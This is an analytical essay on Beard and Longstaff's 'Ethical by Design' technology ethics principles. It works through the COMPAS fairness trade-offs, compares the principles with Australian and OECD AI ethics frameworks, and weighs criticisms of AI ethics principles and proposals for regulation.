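An assurer would find fairness particularly hard to certify, as COMPAS shows. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, gives US courts a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe replied that its high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's figures largely support this, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk rating were arrested again.

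Beard and Longstaff describe this as a conflict between equal accuracy, at about 60% for everyone, and "equal severity of error". They say the two are mathematically incompatible. The conflict is real, but they state it too loosely.

Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in Group A and 30 in Group B will reoffend. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the reoffenders as high-risk, and 60% of the people it flags will reoffend.

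| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Total flags | 50 | 30 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 50 | 12 of 70 |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | about 17% |

The flags are equally reliable, but a person in Group A who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to get one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that such gaps follow from an equation that holds for any tool of this kind:

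$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the false-alarm rate, p is the share of the group that reoffends (its base rate), PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of reoffenders that the tool misses. If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but p differs, FPR has to differ. In the Broward County data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

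Equal accuracy, by contrast, is compatible with equal error rates. Suppose the tool instead catches 60% of reoffenders and correctly clears 60% of everyone else in both groups. It then classifies 60 people correctly in each group, with identical error rates. But its flags are less reliable in Group B, where only 18 of 46 are correct (about 39%), than in Group A, where 30 of 50 are. A judge who took "high risk" to mean the same thing for everyone would be wrong about most of the people flagged in Group B.

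The proven conflict is between equally reliable flags and equal error rates, and it arises whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They note that it also applies to risk scores that people assign, so replacing the software with a judge would not remove the conflict.

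Designers still have to choose, and the right choice depends on what the tool is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-alarm rates matter most for detention, because each false alarm means holding someone who would not have offended. For a screening test that only prompts a second look, missed cases may matter more. This fits the demand that designers give public reasons. But the mathematics doesn't show that the data are fair. The Broward County figures count arrests, and if police watch one group more closely, they will arrest more of its members for the same behaviour. Beard and Longstaff rightly ask whether data on race and justice can ever be free of bias.

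Adding more criteria won't fully solve the assurer's problem. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that if the data for two groups differ at all, a tool can satisfy any finite list of statistical fairness criteria and still violate another. This doesn't make every tool unjust, because many of those further criteria would be of no moral interest. But an assurer who gave a tool a mark reading simply "fair" would promise too much. The assurer could more honestly certify which measure the designers chose and whether their reasons for it are sound.

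Beard and Longstaff also write that, according to one study, human assessors were slightly better than COMPAS at predicting reoffending. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, report that people in that study were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. The people were online recruits, not professional assessors. Lin and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. For violent crime, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, against 60% for people who got no feedback on their answers. But only 11% of those defendants reoffended violently, so predicting that none of them would is about as accurate as COMPAS.

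### When the principles conflict

Beard and Longstaff apply their principles to every part of an artefact. If a single feature fails, they consider the whole artefact ethically unsatisfactory, whatever its benefits. But they also say that designers who use nudges must weigh freedom, benefit and efficiency case by case, and that trade-offs between benefits and harms may be justifiable.

They could answer part of this objection. A designer satisfies the principle of net benefit by weighing harms against benefits, so a good trade-off between the two breaches nothing. This answer doesn't work when the trade-off is between two principles. For example, a limiter that physically prevents a car from exceeding the speed limit reduces the driver's freedom, which designers are supposed to maximise, but leaving it out allows deaths that they are supposed to minimise. If both instructions are absolute,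 the car breaches one of them with or without the limiter, so nobody may build it.

Non-instrumentalism makes the difficulty worse. Beard and Longstaff say that technology should not trade something of intrinsic value for something merely useful, even if the overall benefit would be greater. Every car puts lives at some risk for the sake of convenient transport. Beard and Longstaff surely don't mean to prohibit cars, which they elsewhere use as an example of technology that serves freedom of movement. But they don't explain how much risk to a life is compatible with respecting it.

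Beard and Longstaff's qualifications suggest a milder reading of "maximise freedom". They say that maximising freedom doesn't always mean maximising choice, because too many options can be paralysing. They would forbid a website on which people could sell themselves into slavery, even if the sellers agreed freely. They also ask, without answering, whether a lethal epidemic could justify imposing a technology on people who haven't consented to it. The principle then means something like protecting people's ability to run their own lives, unless there is a strong reason to limit it.

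"All possible uses" needs similar treatment, since nobody can list every use of a hammer. Beard and Longstaff accept that designers are not to blame for uses they could not have foreseen. If designers foresee an abuse they cannot prevent, they may still go ahead if the benefits outweigh the harms, they don't intend the harms, and they have taken all reasonable steps. Designers therefore have to make a serious effort to predict how people will use a product and act on what they find.

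This reading makes the principles usable, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that one failure condemns the whole artefact. The conflict is clearest with the Carmat heart, which fits only a fifth of women. If that counts as a breach of accessibility, the strict rule would have kept the heart from the men it could help without helping the women it doesn't fit. Beard and Longstaff instead ask the company to explain the gap and keep trying to close it, which treats accessibility as a goal to pursue as far as is reasonable. The strict rule makes more sense for failures like deliberate manipulation, which a designer can always avoid by leaving the feature out.

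## Reception in Australia and comparison with AI ethics principles

Beard (2019) presented the report's seven numbered principles in *How to build good technology*, a talk at a Las Vegas conference held by the software company Atlassian. In 2020 he appeared with Ed Santow, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, at a forum run by CEDA, the Committee for Economic Development of Australia. According to CEDA's *PIT Forum 2020*, he compared careless technology to an exploding toaster, which is bad however quickly it was made. He also argued that technology companies can come to value speed without saying so, and then fail to notice what they give up for it. Both men said that ethics frameworks make no difference unless somebody enforces them.

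Beard clearly had an audience. There is much less evidence of other people using the report.

### Citations and one application

The report's clearest link to Australian policy is a citation in *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), which proposed eight principles for AI. Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, drafted them with government funding. The first, that an AI system must generate net benefits, closely resembles the report's principle of net benefit. But weighing benefits against costs is a very common idea, and a citation doesn't show that the report shaped the draft. After public consultation, the government replaced the net benefits principle with a broader one about wellbeing and dropped the separate principles on doing no harm and obeying the law.

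The Australian Human Rights Commission was working on technology at the same time, and its *Discussion Paper* (2019) proposed that AI should comply with human rights law, minimise harm and be accountable. Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021) turned these proposals into detailed recommendations in *Human Rights and Technology Final Report*. The Ethics Centre had made a submission early in the inquiry, but the Commission's section on AI ethical frameworks doesn't cite Beard and Longstaff. It treats the government's principles as the most prominent Australian framework and mentions Microsoft's as an example from industry.

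The academic paper *The Role of Smart Cities in Ethical Design Framework* (Chen, 2025) applies the principles at length, using what it calls the "Beard & Longstaff framework" to assess cities that run their services on large amounts of data. Chen, at Monash University, uses four of the eight principles: self-determination, fairness, accessibility and purpose. Under self-determination, Chen objects to a traffic system in Singapore that collects continuous location data with no clear way to opt out, and to British cameras that record about 30 million vehicle movements a day. Under fairness, Chen criticises New York for putting most of its free internet kiosks in wealthy neighbourhoods.

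The principles work well enough here as headings for finding problems. Chen complains that the people who run these systems assume that safer roads and less congestion outweigh the loss of privacy, but leaves out net benefit, the principle that would test this assumption. Chen also presents the framework as an alternative to utilitarianism and deontology, although Beard and Longstaff drew on both to build it. The only source Chen gives for the claim that the framework "has gained prominence" is the report itself.

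### Longstaff's principles for data

The Ethics Centre has published two offshoots of *Ethical by Design*. Longstaff wrote the first, *Ethical by Design: Evaluating Outcomes* (October 2019), alone, with support from Australia's foreign affairs department and Pulse Lab Jakarta, a joint initiative of the United Nations and the Indonesian government. It came out of a project that explored whether communications and banking data could show if development programmes were improving the lives of women in Afghanistan, without sending observers into dangerous places. The data could also put the women at risk. Longstaff warns that some would be in danger if other people merely found out that they were benefiting.

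Longstaff is much more specific about data than the 2018 report. He tells organisations to treat data as if they held it in trust for the people it came from, whoever legally owns it. Consent should be informed and ideally specific, and people should be able to withdraw it without giving a reason. Designers should start with the strongest anonymisation available and weaken it only where they must.

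He also offers a method for choosing between conflicting principles, which the 2018 report lacks. Decision-makers draw a grid with their options down one side and their values and principles along the top, then give some values and principles more weight. For example, a mining company would usually put safety ahead of efficiency. If the grid produces a deadlock, they look for an "inflection point", a change in the facts or the terms of the debate that opens up a new option. This method is more useful than the rule that one failed principle condemns the whole artefact, and it is hard to see how an organisation could follow both.

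The offshoot also departs from the 2018 report, which offered its principles as a universal standard. Longstaff now says that an organisation's principles should ideally fit the host society and not come from a generic framework. His own example of empowering women shows a difficulty with this view, because he acknowledges that not everyone approves of that aim, and a framework that deferred to those who object could hardly support a project to pursue it.

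### The 2026 edition

The second offshoot, *Ethical by Design: Good Technology Principles for AI*, appeared in May 2026. Its author is Aubrey Blanche, who runs The Ethics Centre's ethical advisory work and previously spent more than 13 years advising multinational technology companies. It has eight principles, and the Centre says each comes with practical actions for applying it.

The Ethics Centre's *The question AI can’t answer for us* (2026) says that the ethical foundations are unchanged but their application is new. The edition covers three subjects that the Centre considers newer to mainstream debate: the environmental impact of training and running AI models, the hidden labour of data labellers and content moderators, and the risks of synthetic content such as deepfakes.

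The second of these seems to be more than a new application of the framework. If the 2026 edition holds AI developers to account for the pay and conditions of data labellers and content moderators, it extends the framework to the supply chain. Beard and Longstaff had discussed the unpaid work that people did for Google by solving reCAPTCHA puzzles, but labelling and moderation are often paid jobs, and the 2018 report had put decent wages among the corporate duties that no design framework covers.

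Generative AI also makes the principle of responsibility harder to apply. The Centre points out that these systems produce outputs that their designers didn't intend and can't fully explain. Designers already couldn't foresee every use of a tool as simple as a hammer, and with generative AI they also can't foresee everything the product will do by itself.

The 2018 report addressed people who design things, whereas The Ethics Centre recommends the new edition to anyone deciding whether and how an organisation should deploy AI. Many of these readers will be buying a system that somebody else designed. The Centre also plans to use the new edition as the basis for its advice to organisations adopting AI, so it has an interest in promoting it.

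### Australia's eight principles

The Australian Government published *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* in November 2019, about a year after the report. The principles are voluntary and apply only to AI. The table lists them beside their closest matches in the report.

| Government principle | Closest match in the report | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Net benefit | The report sets conditions for causing unavoidable harm |
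| Human-centred values | Non-instrumentalism and self-determination | The government relies on human rights |
| Fairness | Fairness and accessibility | The government combines the two and refers to discrimination law |
| Privacy protection and security | None | The report has no principle for either |
| Reliability and safety | Purpose and responsibility | The government asks for safety measures in proportion to the risk |
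| Transparency and explainability | Rules of thumb | The government makes it a principle, with a right to know when AI is involved |
| Contestability | A rule of thumb | The government makes it a principle and asks for a timely process |
| Accountability | Responsibility | The government asks for human oversight, while the report divides blame between designers and users |
| Objectives "clearly identified and justified" (part of wellbeing) | Ought before can | The report asks first whether to build the thing at all |

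The report's most obvious weakness as a guide to AI is that it has no privacy principle. Dawson and colleagues describe a dataset of health information, with names removed, that appeared on an Australian government website in 2016. The publishers expected it to help medical research, but researchers found that they could identify individuals by combining it with other public information, and the dataset was taken down. A team using Beard and Longstaff's report might have foreseen this under the principle of responsibility, by asking what else people could do with the data. Chen deals with privacy under self-determination, which also works. But under either principle the team has to think of privacy for itself, and the report is meant for people who miss ethical problems that aren't obvious.

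The government's list also handles conflicts better. It allows interference with certain human rights where this is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate". That test would let a car maker fit a speed limiter, since a small loss of freedom prevents serious injuries. Beard and Longstaff can reach the same answer only by qualifying their instruction to maximise freedom.

"Ethical by Design" gives better guidance than the government's principles on whether to build something at all. A company can identify and justify its objective, as the government asks, without considering whether it should pursue that objective with AI. For example, an employer that plans to monitor its staff's faces for signs of tiredness can easily justify wanting fewer workplace accidents. The principle "ought before can" directs the employer to consider the monitoring itself, and whether shorter shifts would reduce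 accidents instead.

Data61's draft had come closer to a rule for when to stop. Its sample risk assessment combines a harm's likelihood with its severity and labels the worst combinations "unacceptable". But the sample is too strict, because it rates the consequence as critical if an AI system controls equipment that could kill someone, and a critical consequence is unacceptable even when it is "unlikely". That could rule out a driverless car that was safer than a human driver, yet Dawson and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that delaying such cars could lead to deaths. They offer the assessment only as an example, but it has much the same flaw as Beard and Longstaff's rule that a single failure condemns an artefact.

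International lists address similar topics. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in May 2024. They cover inclusive growth and wellbeing, human rights (including fairness and privacy), transparency, safety and security, and accountability. Under the updated version, there should be ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that threatens to cause undue harm. Beard and Longstaff likewise tell designers to fix, recall or shut down a harmful product, but this is also ordinary product safety practice, so the similarity is not evidence that the OECD used their report. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international examples also refers to the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. Unlike the OECD's principles, the convention is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it.

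### Are such principles useless?

Luke Munn, a media scholar, argues in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022) that AI principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. He calls them meaningless because people disagree about what their key terms mean and so can't apply them. He considers them isolated because the technology industry and the courses that train its staff largely ignore ethics, and toothless because a company that breaks them suffers no consequences.

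Some evidence supports the first charge. Farthing and colleagues cite an experiment by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, who told software engineering students and professional developers to consider their profession's code of ethics when making decisions. The instruction had "no observed effect". *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), a study of researchers and engineers at CSIRO, also describes a gap between high-level principles and techniques that developers can readily adopt.

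Beard and Longstaff give designers questions to work through as well as a code. Bednar's students thought of many more harms when they did something similar, so this format is more likely than a code alone to change what a team notices. However, it doesn't settle what the terms mean. A team can answer every question about fairness and still not know which of two incompatible measures of it to use, as with COMPAS.

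The report answers the charge of isolation best, because Beard and Longstaff largely agree with it and call for better ethics education. At the CEDA forum, Beard added that ethics should be taught throughout a technical degree, not in one module at the end. The Human Rights Commission went further by specifying who should act, recommending that universities and vocational colleges teach "human rights by design", which means considering human rights at every stage of a product's life, and that professional bodies make training in it compulsory.

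Munn's criticism that ethics principles are toothless is right about the report as it stands. The report's proposal for independent assurance is at least an attempt to create consequences, and it is close to the auditing that Munn prefers to principles. A company that failed a check would lose its assurance mark, but it could still sell the product without one, and the loss would hurt only if customers valued the mark.

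In *Blind Spots in AI Ethics* (2022), Thilo Hagendorff argues that AI ethics concentrates on explainability, fairness and privacy partly because engineers can turn them into technical problems. He thinks it neglects the low-paid workers who label data, the environmental impact of AI, and animals. This criticism only partly applies to the 2018 report. Engineers cannot measure "ought before can", and non-instrumentalism protects ecosystems and some animals as well as people. But the report covers the energy and materials that a product consumes in much less detail, and does not mention data labellers. The 2026 edition covers both subjects.

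### What the law should require

In October 2025 the government published the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which it describes as evolving its eight principles from 2019 and a voluntary safety standard into six practices. These are to decide who is accountable, understand and plan for impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor systems, and keep humans in control. The practices are easier to check than a principle like "human-centred values", because an auditor can ask for the name of the accountable person or the test results. But they mostly concern how to run an AI system well, and an organisation could follow all six while using a system it should never have adopted.

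The guidance is still voluntary. It doesn't settle what the law should make compulsory, which Beard and Longstaff left to regulators.

"Ought before can" would be hard to enforce as a general duty, since a court can't easily judge whether a company thought hard enough about its reasons. But it can become law one technology at a time, and Longstaff sees the same idea behind the international bans on chemical and biological weapons. The principles of purpose and net benefit raise a similar problem, because a law requiring every product to serve the common good would let officials block harmless toys.

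The Human Rights Commission's proposals are easier to enforce. The Commission wanted government bodies to assess the effect on human rights before using AI to make decisions, tell people when they have used it, give reasons for the decisions and allow an independent review. It cites a national survey of 1,058 adults in which 85% wanted to know if a government decision about them was automated, 88% wanted reasons and 87% supported a right to appeal.

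Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why these rights matter. As Chen recounts, the government used data matching and algorithms to reclaim supposed welfare overpayments, and imposed wrongful debts on vulnerable people. Its stated purpose, recovering money people owed, would have passed most ethical checklists. Its victims needed an explanation of the debt and a quick way to dispute it. Beard and Longstaff include both kinds of protection, but only as rules of thumb, so the strongest candidates for legislation are not among their eight principles.
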